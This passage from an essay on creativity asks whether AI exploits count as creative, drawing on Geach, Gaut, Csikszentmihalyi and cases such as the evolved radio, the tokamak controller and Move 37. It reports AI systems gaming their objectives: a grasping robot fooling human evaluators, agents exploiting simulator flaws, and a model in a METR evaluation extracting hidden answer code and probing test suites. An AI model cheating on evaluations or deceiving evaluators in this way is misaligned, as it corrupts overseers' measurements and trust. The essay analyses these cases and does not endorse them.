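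The physicist Mario Krenn told Dharna and colleagues about a result that he hadn't expected and was delighted to have. In 2014, he wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from the optical equipment in his laboratory and calculated what each would produce. It began with random arrangements and saved useful ones to build on later. Krenn was looking for complex forms of entanglement, in which photons have linked properties. One piece of equipment was a crystal that produces photons in pairs. If a pair has three-dimensional entanglement, its photons can be both red, both green or both blue. Krenn gave the program two crystals and enough resources for two pairs, so he assumed that the upper limit was:

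3 × 3 = 9 dimensions

When he came back a week later, the program had found a state with 10.

The program used only the equipment Krenn allowed. He says it overcame a limit he had imposed, which makes it sound like an exploit, but the limit was his prediction. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal or the second produced all the photons, and quantum mechanics permits both possibilities to exist together. This made the photons' crystal of origin something extra to entangle. The program had rediscovered a technique from an early-1990s experiment that Krenn didn't know about, and that nobody had applied to this kind of entanglement. He hadn't expected the technique or intended to use it, but it gave him what he wanted, more complex entanglement from limited equipment.

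If the tenth dimension had come from a bug in Krenn's simulator, it would have been just as unexpected, and the program would have reported it the same way. But he would have had no use for it, because the experiment wouldn't have worked in a laboratory. Krenn needed a few days of discussion with his adviser, Anton Zeilinger, to work out what the program had done.

In other cases, the designers don't have a definite wish. Sumeet Batra and colleagues applied an algorithm that searches for as many different ways of moving as possible to a simulated humanoid robot. The algorithm distinguished gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Simulations like this usually restart when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. The team removed that rule to see what, if anything, the algorithm would find. The robot immediately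 fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, so that its feet hardly ever touched the ground. The researchers had thought zero contact time for both feet was unreachable.

Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit, but it is hard to say which intention it failed to fulfil. The maker of the simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground wanted it to walk. Batra's team, by contrast, wanted variety, and the gait was an extreme example of it. They may have had some preference for robots that stay upright, but they had deliberately removed the rule that enforced it. The algorithm's objective rewards new behaviour, so the gait did well by that standard. The designers' intent either mildly favours the gait or gives no basis for judging it.

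Bowen Baker and colleagues had clearer wishes for their simulated hide-and-seek game, and the result met some of them. They trained two teams of agents to play in an area with movable blocks, ramps and walls. At first there was no boundary, and the hiders won by grabbing a wall and running away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area, and play developed as they had hoped. Hiders blocked the entrances to their rooms, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Eventually, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and surf it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

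The surfing seekers found the hiders, which the objective rewarded and the designers wanted. The designers also wanted creative strategies that human players might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics. Surfing was certainly inventive, but it relied on such a flaw. Its value to the designers therefore depends on how they weigh inventive play against sound physics. If each contributes half of the usefulness, surfing has a U of 0.5 in Simonton's formula. If sound physics is required for any usefulness, U is 0, as it was for the boat.

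Dharna and colleagues want AI systems that can "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions". This works as a standard for value only if people's intentions are broad enough to allow surprise, since someone who would accept only one particular arrangement of crystals doesn't need a search.

### Intentions that form late

Intentions are often incomplete, and designers discover some of them only when they see a result they dislike. Researchers trained a reinforcement-learning system to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines plasma with magnets. The system kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center hadn't thought possible. But it did so with coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the researchers not to use the strategy again because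 they were afraid that something would break. The researchers removed those coils from the system's control and retrained it successfully.

Nobody had told the system to protect the reactor, but the physicists surely wanted it protected all along and would have said so if asked. This suggests a test for defenders of intent. A solution fails if the designers would have ruled it out had someone described it to them before the search. The tokamak strategy fails this test and Krenn's experiment passes it.

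The test is less useful when a solution changes what the designer wants. A designer who sees a robot gliding on its hips might decide that gliding is worth having. The solution would then be valuable by a standard that didn't exist when the search began. A defender of the test could refuse to count such changes, but would then be ignoring the considered opinion of the person whose purposes are supposed to matter. Counting them makes the designer's reaction the judge instead of the intent behind the objective.

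A designer's reaction can also be mistaken. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot to grasp objects by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. Because the people saw the scene from only one angle, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved, although the robot hadn't done what they wanted. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues to help people judge depth.

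The best version of the view therefore seems to be that a solution has value if the designers would want it once they understood how it worked. By this standard, Krenn's experiment has value and the robot's trick does not. The finished product isn't always enough to judge a solution's value, because a real discovery and a bug may look the same until someone investigates.

### Whose intent, and which aim

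Members of the same project may want different things. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the tokamak work, called it "really cool" that reinforcement learning uses everything it can to get a reward. The physicists were also impressed, but they were responsible for the reactor. DeepMind draws a similar contrast between people who develop algorithms and people who want blocks stacked.

Defenders of intent can reply that value is always value to someone. The tokamak strategy was valuable as a demonstration of what a learning system could find, but had little value as a way of running a reactor. This reply is sensible, but anyone who gives it must drop the simple claim that exploits are uncreative. The strategy would be creative relative to one person's purposes and uncreative relative to another's, as Colin's view of norms would suggest. This doesn't support judging by the stated objective,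 since people who want different things would also write different objectives.

It also isn't obvious why only the designers' wishes should count, since the people who set an objective are only some of those who may find its results useful or harmful. Dharna and colleagues, writing about safety rather than creativity, argue that deciding whose preferences should govern an AI system isn't a purely technical problem. They want the people whom AI affects to have a say, and expect the answers to need regular review as attitudes and laws change.

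A single designer can also have an immediate aim and a further one. OpenAI wanted its boat to finish the race because it was measuring how well its systems learned. Finishing was a proxy for learning, much as points were a proxy for racing. If the boat had finished every race by a trick that required no learning, it would have achieved the immediate aim and defeated the further one.

Skalse and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which the proxy rewards a narrow task and the true reward represents broad human values. Their theorem implies that such a pair is always hackable when all policies are available, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition. This is a problem for anyone who rejects the stated objective because it only approximates the designer's intent. That intent may itself only approximate a deeper one, so nearly every success would count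 as an exploit by some deeper standard.

The most practical purpose to judge by is the one the designers use to decide whether to accept a solution. For the boat, that aim was racing, and for the tokamak, it was stable plasma in a reactor that still worked afterwards. This rule fits most of the cases people write about, where nobody on the team wanted the result. It is still a choice, because the designers' intentions don't determine which purpose should count.

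### Worse than useless

An exploit can also have negative value. In the three-policy example, circling and standing still both have a true return of 0. But the lagoon boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, and the owner of a real boat would rather leave it at the dock. If circling has a true return of −1, it does worse than standing still on the true reward but better on points, so the example contains two reversals instead of one. Osei's true reward has the same limitation as the original table, since it gives nothing for dirt under a rug or in plain view, though most people would rather know where the dirt is.

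Simonton's formula has no room for this because U runs from 0 to 1. Allowing a negative U produces odd results. With the earlier scores for novelty and surprise and a U of −0.5, the boat gets:

C = 0.8 × (−0.5) × 0.9 = −0.36

If the exploit's novelty were 1 instead of 0.8, its creativity would fall to −0.45. So a more original exploit would be less creative than a dull one that did equal damage, which isn't what anyone means by "creative".

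Defenders of intent can avoid this by treating value as a requirement that a product either meets or doesn't. Harmful and useless products then both fail it, so neither is creative. But this puts a robot that slides along the floor in the same category as a controller that could break a reactor, so people who care about the difference need a separate measure of harm.

### One model, three time horizons

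The choice between objective and intent can also change a measurement. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tests models on software tasks and estimates a 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the figure doesn't measure how long the model can run continuously.

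Sol often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

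An invented example shows how the treatment of cheating affects the estimate. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats successfully on three. Its success rate could be any of these:

- 4/10 = 40 percent, if cheating counts as failure
- 4/7 ≈ 57 percent, if the evaluator drops the attempts that involved cheating
- 7/10 = 70 percent, if cheating counts as success

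If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds less than half the time and its time horizon is probably shorter than 20 hours. Otherwise, it is probably longer. METR's estimates for Sol varied much more than this:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the attempts | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
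| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as success means judging the model by the stated objective, since it achieved the result that the scoring checks for. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which means judging the model by METR's intent. The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

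Dropping the attempts isn't a neutral compromise, because it removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. This is why the interval for this estimate is so wide. The estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

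The measurement problem seems to be getting worse. METR's later report on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), described the capabilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

METR's standard method judges by intent, so it gives a cheating attempt the same zero as an honest failure. The zero is correct for the work, because a model that finds the expected answer in hidden code hasn't done the task. But it may understate the model's ability, which is what METR wants to know, since cheating and honest failure may be evidence of very different abilities. Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a way to cheat, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

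## Being good of its kind

A cheating attempt that deserves zero as a piece of work might deserve a high mark as a demonstration of what the model can do. Philosophers use *attributive value* to mean the value a thing has as a member of some kind. If this is the value creativity requires, an exploit can be a poor solution and still be creative, because it is excellent as something else, such as a demonstration.

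### Good burglars and good torture devices

The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Peter Geach, whose *Good and Evil* distinguishes two ways an adjective can combine with a noun. A red book is a book and is red, so Geach calls "red" a predicative adjective. He calls "big" attributive, because a big flea is a flea but isn't simply big. If it were, it would be a big animal.

Geach argues that "good" works like "big". Suppose you can see only that a distant object is red, while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together you know that it is a red car. You couldn't learn that it was a good car this way, because nobody can tell that a thing is good without knowing what it is.

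"Good" can depend on the kind of thing being judged without being vague. Geach compares it to "the square of". No single multiplier turns every number into its square, but each number has exactly one square. Similarly, once someone names the kind, what counts as a good one is a matter of description, not taste. Calling a man a good burglar describes his skill without commending him, and a good chess move needn't be a good human act.

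Berys Gaut uses the distinction between being good and being good of its kind to deal with creative wrongdoing. People call some new murders, frauds and instruments of torture creative, although these do nothing but harm. This is a problem for anyone who thinks creativity requires value. Gaut replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a new way of using blades and pulleys has to be good as a method of torture to be creative, but it doesn't have to be good. According to Pearson (2020), in *The Value of Malevolent Creativity*, Gaut's condition doesn't even require the product to be good for anyone. A terrorist's plan can meet it by being good as a plan, even if the police prevent the attack.

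Exploits seem to fit this account easily. The Lego arm's flipped block was a bad stack but a good way of collecting the reward. "Exploit" may also name a kind with its own standards, although even a good exploit has to be a bad solution, since otherwise it wouldn't be an exploit. Someone hired to find holes in a benchmark would prefer an exploit that took little effort, worked reliably and was hard to notice, much as the commando leader in Geach's example needs good burglars for a special job.

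### The evolved radio

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design electronic circuits. Bird and Layzell describe the experiment in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell built a board covered in electronic switches and plugged ten transistors into it. By turning switches on and off, a computer could wire the transistors into a new circuit in less than a millisecond. The algorithm chose the switch settings and scored each circuit on its measured behaviour, without simulation.

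The target was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip, so Layzell wanted to do without them. In his first attempts, he rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation. This didn't work, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, and the algorithm had nothing to improve. He therefore rewarded a strong output of any sort, even noise, to get evolution started. The resulting fitness function was:

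fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, and f is its average frequency over 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest readings are f_min and f_max, so their ratio rewards a steady frequency. The last bracket rewards closeness to the target. The constant k converts frequency into volts, with 25 kHz equal to 3 volts. A circuit with a frequency of 60 cycles per second or less scored only a, which kept mains hum from counting as oscillation.

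The 20 readings cover 2 milliseconds, long enough for about 50 cycles at 25 kHz. Some invented figures show why this matters, assuming that the strength is also in volts. A perfectly steady oscillator at the target frequency, with a strength of 0.1 volts, gets:

0.1 + 3 × 1 × 1 = 3.1

Now take a circuit with an output of 0.05 volts and an average frequency of 24 kHz, which is 96 percent of the target. If its lowest reading is 95 percent of its highest, it gets:

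0.05 + 3 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 2.79

If the second circuit's frequency wanders between 10 and 40 kHz over a longer period, with the same average, its steadiness falls to 0.25 and its score to about 0.77. A circuit that is steady for only 2 milliseconds can therefore score almost as well as a real oscillator.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded, a little cautiously, that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, which were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws hardly any current. The circuits used the printed tracks on the board as the aerial,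 connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms as the input. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near.

The radio fails as an oscillator, and it may not be one, since it took its signal from elsewhere. Geach says that "bad" works rather like "forged", and a forged banknote isn't a banknote.

The radio is harder to judge as a receiver. Bird and Layzell believed it was only the second device to construct its own sensor, in a process like the one that turned the gill bones of fish into parts of the mammalian ear. The first was Gordon Pask's electrochemical "ear", demonstrated in 1958. Pask placed electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where the current made iron threads grow, and rewarded the system with more current when it behaved as he wanted. In about half a day he trained it to distinguish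 a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100. The radio is impressive as a device that constructed its own sensor, but it would be useless as a household radio because it received only weak interference from nearby computers.

The radio was a very good entry for the fitness function and an excellent, though unplanned, test of the apparatus. It exposed the short sampling period and showed that the board's own switches and tracks could become working parts of a circuit. Other circuits led to similar discoveries. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed through the instrument, and some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell conclude that evolution in hardware may exploit any physical property of its surroundings that can affect a circuit. They argue that the radio couldn't have evolved in simulation,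 because a programmer has to decide beforehand what the simulated circuits can sense.

### The kind its creator intended

No one can apply Gaut's condition to the radio without first choosing a kind. Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, make this objection in general terms (Alexander Bird is the philosopher, and Jon Bird worked on the radio). An object belongs to many kinds and may be good by the standards of one but bad by those of another. They suggest that the relevant kind is usually the one the creator intended, which would at least narrow the choice.

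Hills and Bird then argue that creative work can fail even by that standard. A torturer may use creativity in designing a new version of the rack that turns out to kill too quickly to be a good method of torture. Gottlob Frege's *Grundgesetze* was supposed to derive mathematics from the laws of logic, but it contained a contradiction. The book did inspire Bertrand Russell, but they reply that Frege would have been just as creative if nobody had read it. Girolamo Saccheri's attempts in 1733 to prove Euclid's parallel postulate also failed, and mathematicians ignored them, yet historians recognize their creativity.

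The foiled terrorist plot doesn't help Gaut here, because it was a good plan that somebody stopped, whereas the faults in the rack and in Frege's system were part of the design. A defender of Gaut could say that the relevant kind is "attempt", since a good attempt may fail, and that Frege's work was a very good attempt to derive mathematics from logic. This seems reasonable, and it may be what people mean when they praise a failed theory.

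But this doesn't support calling the radio creative. Frege failed at what he was trying to do, while the radio circuits did something else well enough to be rewarded. Few people would call them good attempts at an oscillator. Someone can therefore accept that Frege was creative despite his failure without accepting that exploits are creative, because an exploit's claim to creativity usually rests on what it succeeded at.

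### Who fills the creator's place

To apply the intended-kind rule to an exploit, we need to know who the creator is. If it is the designer, the radio is judged as a 25 kHz oscillator and fails. The rule then gives the same verdict as judging by the designer's intent, and it has the same problem that a designer's aims can be incomplete or compete with each other. Layzell wanted oscillators, but he had built the board to investigate hardware evolution, and the radio was good for that.

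If the creator is the optimizer, there may be no intended kind, because an evolutionary algorithm doesn't intend anything. The nearest substitute is what the algorithm selects for. The radio's kind is then "circuit that scores highly on this fitness function", so the radio is judged by the stated objective and counts as good of its kind.

In its corrected form, *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, credits "the circuits" with using the board's tracks to make an aerial. The article originally said "we" had done so, but the journal's editors later printed a correction, explaining that late editorial changes had misrepresented the experiment. The article also predicts that artworks made with systems of this type would have no clear creator, since the artist and the system would both take part. In that case, "the kind its creator intended" might not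 refer to anything.

The article does call the radio creative in one sense. It uses Peter Cariani's classification, in which a system is "creatively emergent" if it generates new basic elements instead of recombining the ones it has. The radio qualifies because it acquired a sensor that nobody had given it. Cariani's term doesn't require the new element to be useful, so it can't settle whether the radio meets a value criterion.

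Natural selection offers another way to assign a kind without a creator. No one intended the small bones of the middle ear to carry sound, but they are good at it, and natural selection preserved them partly for that reason. A defender of attributive value could say that a thing's kind is whatever selection kept it for. Layzell's algorithm kept the radio circuits for their scores, and kept their makeshift aerials because the aerials raised those scores. So under this proposal, too, the stated objective determines the kind, and choosing between objective and intent now means choosing between two candidates for the creator.

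### Other versions of the value condition

Pearson surveys several attempts to reconcile the value condition with harmful creativity. The radio harmed nobody, but the proposals still treat it differently.

| Proposal | What it requires | Verdict on the radio |
|---|---|---|
| David Novitz | Harmful inventions aren't creative; they are "ingenious destructiveness" | Harm doesn't exclude it, but it still needs some value |
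| Arthur Cropley, David Cropley and James Kaufman | The product satisfies the need for which it was created | Fails, if the need was for an oscillator |
| Livingston | Originality in devising an effective means to some end | Passes, if a high score counts as an end |
| Gaut | The product is good of its kind | Depends on the kind |
| Hills and Bird | No value at all | Value doesn't matter |

Cropley, Cropley and Kaufman call new things that don't work merely aesthetic. That label would cover the radio, which is odd because nobody built the circuit to be looked at. Their condition also excludes the foiled terrorist plot, as Gaut objected. Livingston, in *Explicating ‘creativity’*, requires only an effective means to *some* end. According to Pearson, he holds that creative failures make some progress towards their ends, as the early failures in aviation did. The radio made little progress towards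 an oscillator, so it fails Livingston's condition if the end is Layzell's but meets it if the end is a high score.

Pearson himself proposes that the value lies in the person who calls something creative. When we see that a thing breaks the categories we would have used for it, we feel a kind of surprise related to wonder and curiosity. This surprise is worth having, even when horror or anger outweighs it. He concludes that we are justified in calling a product creative if we perceive it as strikingly original in this way and justifiably believe that it came from purposeful agency that wasn't merely copying.

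The radio seems to meet the first condition. Someone expecting an oscillator would have to rethink what the circuit was, and most engineers would take some pleasure in learning what it was doing. Circuits that only amplified noise would not meet it. Each might produce a new pattern, but they would all fall easily under "noise", as Pearson says of a madman's ramblings. The second condition is the obstacle, because Pearson leaves open whether evolutionary processes count as agents. He remarks that a cowpat resembling the *Mona Lisa* wouldn't be creative, however much we marvelled at it.

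On this view, whether the radio works as an oscillator doesn't affect its creativity. Pearson accepts that striking originality already satisfies the value condition, so the condition can no longer separate exploits from wanted solutions. Move 37 and the lagoon boat would both pass. His evidence for the feeling is also hard to test. A colleague told him that she considered Bernie Madoff's fraud creative but felt nothing rewarding about it. When she couldn't explain how it differed from ordinary investment fraud, he concluded that she was relying on other people's surprise. He may well be right about her, but if anyone who reports no such feeling turns out to be insufficiently informed, it's hard to see what would count against the theory.

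### Whether every novelty is good of some kind

The value criterion is supposed to exclude original nonsense, but a long meaningless string of letters can be a good password. A failed bridge may be a good warning to engineers, and any object is a good example of things exactly like itself. If being good of one kind is enough to count as valuable, the criterion excludes nothing.

Geach thinks some words are too empty to supply a standard. He says it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event. It was bad for a living organism, a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, and a good or bad act by the murderers. This rules out words as general as "event" and "thing", but the troublesome kinds are usually too specific.

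Another possible limit is that the kind must exist before the product does. This excludes "things exactly like this one" but rarely excludes real inventions, because the first member of a new kind usually belongs to an older kind too. Pask's ear was the first device of its type, but people could judge it as a way of telling tones apart. The rule does little to narrow the choice of kind for the radio, though, because oscillators, receivers and the fitness function all existed before it did.

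Grant, in *Creativity as an Artistic Merit*, points out that creativity helps to make works of art good but doesn't help to make many other creative things good of their kind. Being creative doesn't make an explanation better, for example. The danger of an empty criterion is therefore greatest in art, where being new in the right way is already part of being good. It is smaller for something like an oscillator, which has to oscillate however novel it is.

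A more useful limit would admit only kinds whose members somebody wants. Geach says that a person who wants a thing of some kind will normally choose one they think is good, and that people who don't know what a hygrometer is for don't fully understand what a good one would be. Under this limit, nobody could defend a failed bridge by inventing a kind that interests no one. But the password would still qualify, and so would the exploit, since people who test benchmarks want exploits. Different people want different things from the same object, and even Layzell wanted an oscillator when he set up the experiment but valued the radio as a new type of sensor when he and Bird wrote about it.

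## The community as the judge

Communities, as well as individuals, judge what is valuable. Journal editors decide which papers to print, curators decide which paintings to hang, and chess players decide which of their rivals' openings to copy. Some psychologists think a community's acceptance is part of what makes a thing creative, not just evidence that it is. On their view, an exploit's creativity depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

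### Person, domain and field

Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi (2014), in *The Systems Model of Creativity*, a volume of his collected papers, argues that psychologists spent decades asking what creativity is without asking where it is. In a chapter from 1988, he concludes that it is neither in the creator's head nor in the work. It comes from the interaction of three things:

- The *domain* is a body of rules, works and practices, such as Chinese cooking or nuclear physics, which people have to learn before they can add to it.
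- The *person* takes something from the domain and changes it.
- The *field* is everyone who can affect the domain, and its members decide which changes to keep.

A change that the field accepts becomes part of the domain, and the next generation learns it. Csikszentmihalyi compares this to evolution, in which organisms vary, the environment selects among them, and genes pass on the result.

He calls the most influential members of a field its gatekeepers. In art, they include critics, dealers, collectors and curators. He writes that if a thousand high school physics teachers thought a new idea was pure genius, they probably couldn't get it into the textbooks, whereas half a dozen Nobel Prize winners might. A field can also shrink to a single gatekeeper, as Soviet genetics did for almost a generation, and that gatekeeper chose ideas more for their ideology than for their biology.

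Fields reject most of what people offer them. In his lecture *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture* (1997), Csikszentmihalyi notes that over half a million Americans told the census they were artists, while the average person in a national survey could name fewer than two living artists, and most respondents named Picasso, who had died decades earlier.

### Making a thing creative

Csikszentmihalyi thinks a field's judgment helps make a work creative, much as a vote makes somebody mayor, rather than detecting creativity that was already there. He calls social agreement "one of the constitutive aspects of creativity", though only one, because somebody still has to produce the change that the field judges.

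Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, claimed that his program BACON was creative because it could rederive famous results such as Kepler's laws. Csikszentmihalyi replies that a perfect forgery of a Rembrandt may equal the original in skill and beauty, but only Rembrandt changed painting. Nobody can tell whether a canvas or an equation changed anything just by looking at it. This argument would count equally against a person who rederived Kepler's laws, so it isn't an objection to programs as such. It also doesn't count against most exploits, which are new.

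Csikszentmihalyi also discusses Gregor Mendel's 1860s experiments on inheritance. He draws on the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, who argued that Mendel's work couldn't have been a contribution to genetics at the time. Its importance for natural selection emerged only in 1900, when William Bateson and others were looking for a mechanism to explain why some traits don't blend. Csikszentmihalyi therefore places Mendel's creativity in his mind, his experiments and the use later scientists made of them.

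In the lecture, Csikszentmihalyi goes further and says that until somebody validates an idea, there may be "originality but not creativity". In his view, Van Gogh's canvases became creative only when later artists, critics and collectors interpreted them by new standards. He thinks the question of whether they would have been creative anyway is "too metaphysical" for science.

Not all of this supports the strong claim. Csikszentmihalyi points out that most people believe Einstein was creative because experts told them so. But most people believe in electrons for the same reason, and physicists don't create electrons by agreeing about them. The cases of the forger and Mendel are better arguments because they show that if creativity means changing a domain, it needs people who take up the change, though they don't show that those people can't be wrong about its value.

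Some of his own evidence is also awkward for the claim. In his long study of art students, the young women showed at least as much creative potential as the men. Twenty years later, several of the men had won outstanding recognition but none of the women had. He concludes that outside factors were "inhibiting the expression of creativity in women", which suggests that the women's creativity existed before any field accepted it. He could reply that only their potential existed, but that would mean the art world's prejudice made the women less creative. Most people would say that it left their creativity unrecognized.

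### Consensual assessment

The psychologist Teresa Amabile turned the community's verdict into a laboratory method, the consensual assessment technique. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) gives her working definition, which is that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers, meaning people familiar with the domain, independently agree that it is. Amabile also has a theoretical definition, a version of the standard definition for open-ended tasks, but researchers don't give it to the judges.

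In a typical study, participants get cardboard, glue and coloured paper shapes, and have about 15 minutes to make a design that "makes them feel silly". About ten judges, often artists or graduate art students, then rate the collages. The method has several rules:

- The judges have roughly equal experience of the domain.
- They work alone, without training or criteria from the researchers.
- They rate the products against each other, not against the greatest works in the domain.
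- Each judge sees the products in a different random order.
- If the task is new to the method, the judges also rate technical quality, so that researchers can check whether "creative" just means "well made".

The researchers then calculate how well the judges agree. Amabile originally used this formula, in which n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the ratings of any two of them:

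reliability = (n × r) / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Researchers usually accept a reliability of 0.70 or more. Ten judges can reach it with an average correlation of only 0.2:

(10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.71

Three judges would need an average correlation of about 0.44. The formula measures how stable the panel's combined rating is, and a large panel can produce a stable rating even if any two members often disagree. This is a sensible way to measure something, but that sort of agreement is a weak basis for a definition. Hennessey and colleagues treat reliability as equivalent to validity. They write that if appropriate judges independently agree that a product is highly creative, it "can and must be accepted as such".

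Baer, in *The Trouble with "Creativity"*, defends consensual assessment by comparing it to the Nobel and Pulitzer Prizes, which experts in the relevant domain also decide. He says that experts may change their minds, but that their consensus at any given moment determines which work is creative. The comparison is rather loose, because prize committees discuss the candidates, which consensual assessment forbids. Their decisions also affect what people read and remember, while a panel's rating of a collage has no effect on art.

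Suppose a researcher used the method to rate the Lego arm's flipped block. Judges compare the products with each other, so they would find the flip more creative among ten ordinary stacks than among ten elaborate loopholes. In the collage studies, ratings of creativity were usually close to ratings of novelty and had little connection with ratings of technical quality. If judges of robots behave similarly, they could call the flip creative without thinking it a good way to stack blocks.

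The researcher would also have to choose the judges, and Baer's work suggests that no experts are qualified to judge creativity in every domain. He had eighth-grade students write a poem, a story, a mathematical word problem and an equation, which experts rated by Amabile's method. Correlations between the same students' ratings on different tasks ranged from −0.20 to 0.31, and only one was statistically significant. After many similar results, Baer concluded that creativity exists only within particular domains. If he is right, somebody has to decide which domain the flip belongs to before anyone can judge it.

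### What players adopted and researchers removed

In Go, a shoulder hit is a move placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Players learn to make it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo's Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo and watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that people there spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go and trying to work out the program's plan.

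Go players later accepted the move. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, rediscovered corner sequences that people had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. According to David Silver, professionals now study the new sequences and play them in top competitions. Dharna and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found human play had improved. This is acceptance in Csikszentmihalyi's full sense, because the gatekeepers have changed the domain and now pass on the changed version.

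The poker program Libratus had a similar reception. If there is $100 in the pot, a human player will usually bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 if they are being bold. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. It beat top professionals in 2017, even though its developers gave them a log each evening of all the hands it had held that day. Weak players already made large "overbets" for no good reason, which was partly why strong players avoided them. Libratus made them with the right hands at the right moments, which was new. Noam Brown, who led the project, says that the technique was one of the main things the experts took away from the match, and that it has become much more popular in high-stakes games.

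Researchers usually respond to exploits by removing them. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a benchmark in which teams of agents fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. They rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. But one of the game's races has shields that recover over time, so instead of finishing off these opponents, the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again. After the researchers patched the exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

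Communities seem to keep the strategies their own members can use. Go players could use Move 37 in their next game, and poker players could use overbets at the next table, but the trick with the shields was useless to anyone who wasn't collecting that particular reward. Novelty and high scores don't explain the difference in reception, since all of these strategies had both.

These cases don't show much about whether the community is a better judge than the others. Move 37 was a success by both the stated objective and the designers' intent, and Go players judge moves by winning too. A more revealing case is Diplodocus, a program that Meta built to play a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk. When it played Germany, usually a land power, it built fleets and gambled that France wouldn't attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a related program, saw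 that this was extremely effective, but he accepted only part of the strategy that the score favoured. He borrowed some of the program's style but still doesn't play the full opening, although he suspects it would improve his average, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game in which he would otherwise do well.

### People who collect exploits

Researchers who remove an exploit from their software often still tell the story, and for years they mostly did so informally. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, gathered such stories from evolutionary computation and artificial life. Dharna and colleagues present their collection as its sequel, covering more areas of AI. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are newly documented accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from interviews, papers and other public sources. The collectors invite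 people to submit more to a public repository. They mostly exclude staged tests of whether a system will blackmail or manipulate someone, and prefer surprises that appeared during research on something else.

This community looks a lot like a field. It has gatekeepers, criteria for admission, and a growing set of cases for newcomers to learn, and its members call exploits creative. It is also fairly small, since Lehman co-authored both collections.

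But collecting a thing doesn't always mean valuing it. When a medical journal publishes a report of an unusual tumour, its editors value the report, not the tumour. Dharna and colleagues give mostly this kind of reason for their collection. They want to inform future research and to show that unexpected behaviour is common enough for people to prepare for it. For those purposes, another exploit that taught the same lesson would have served as well.

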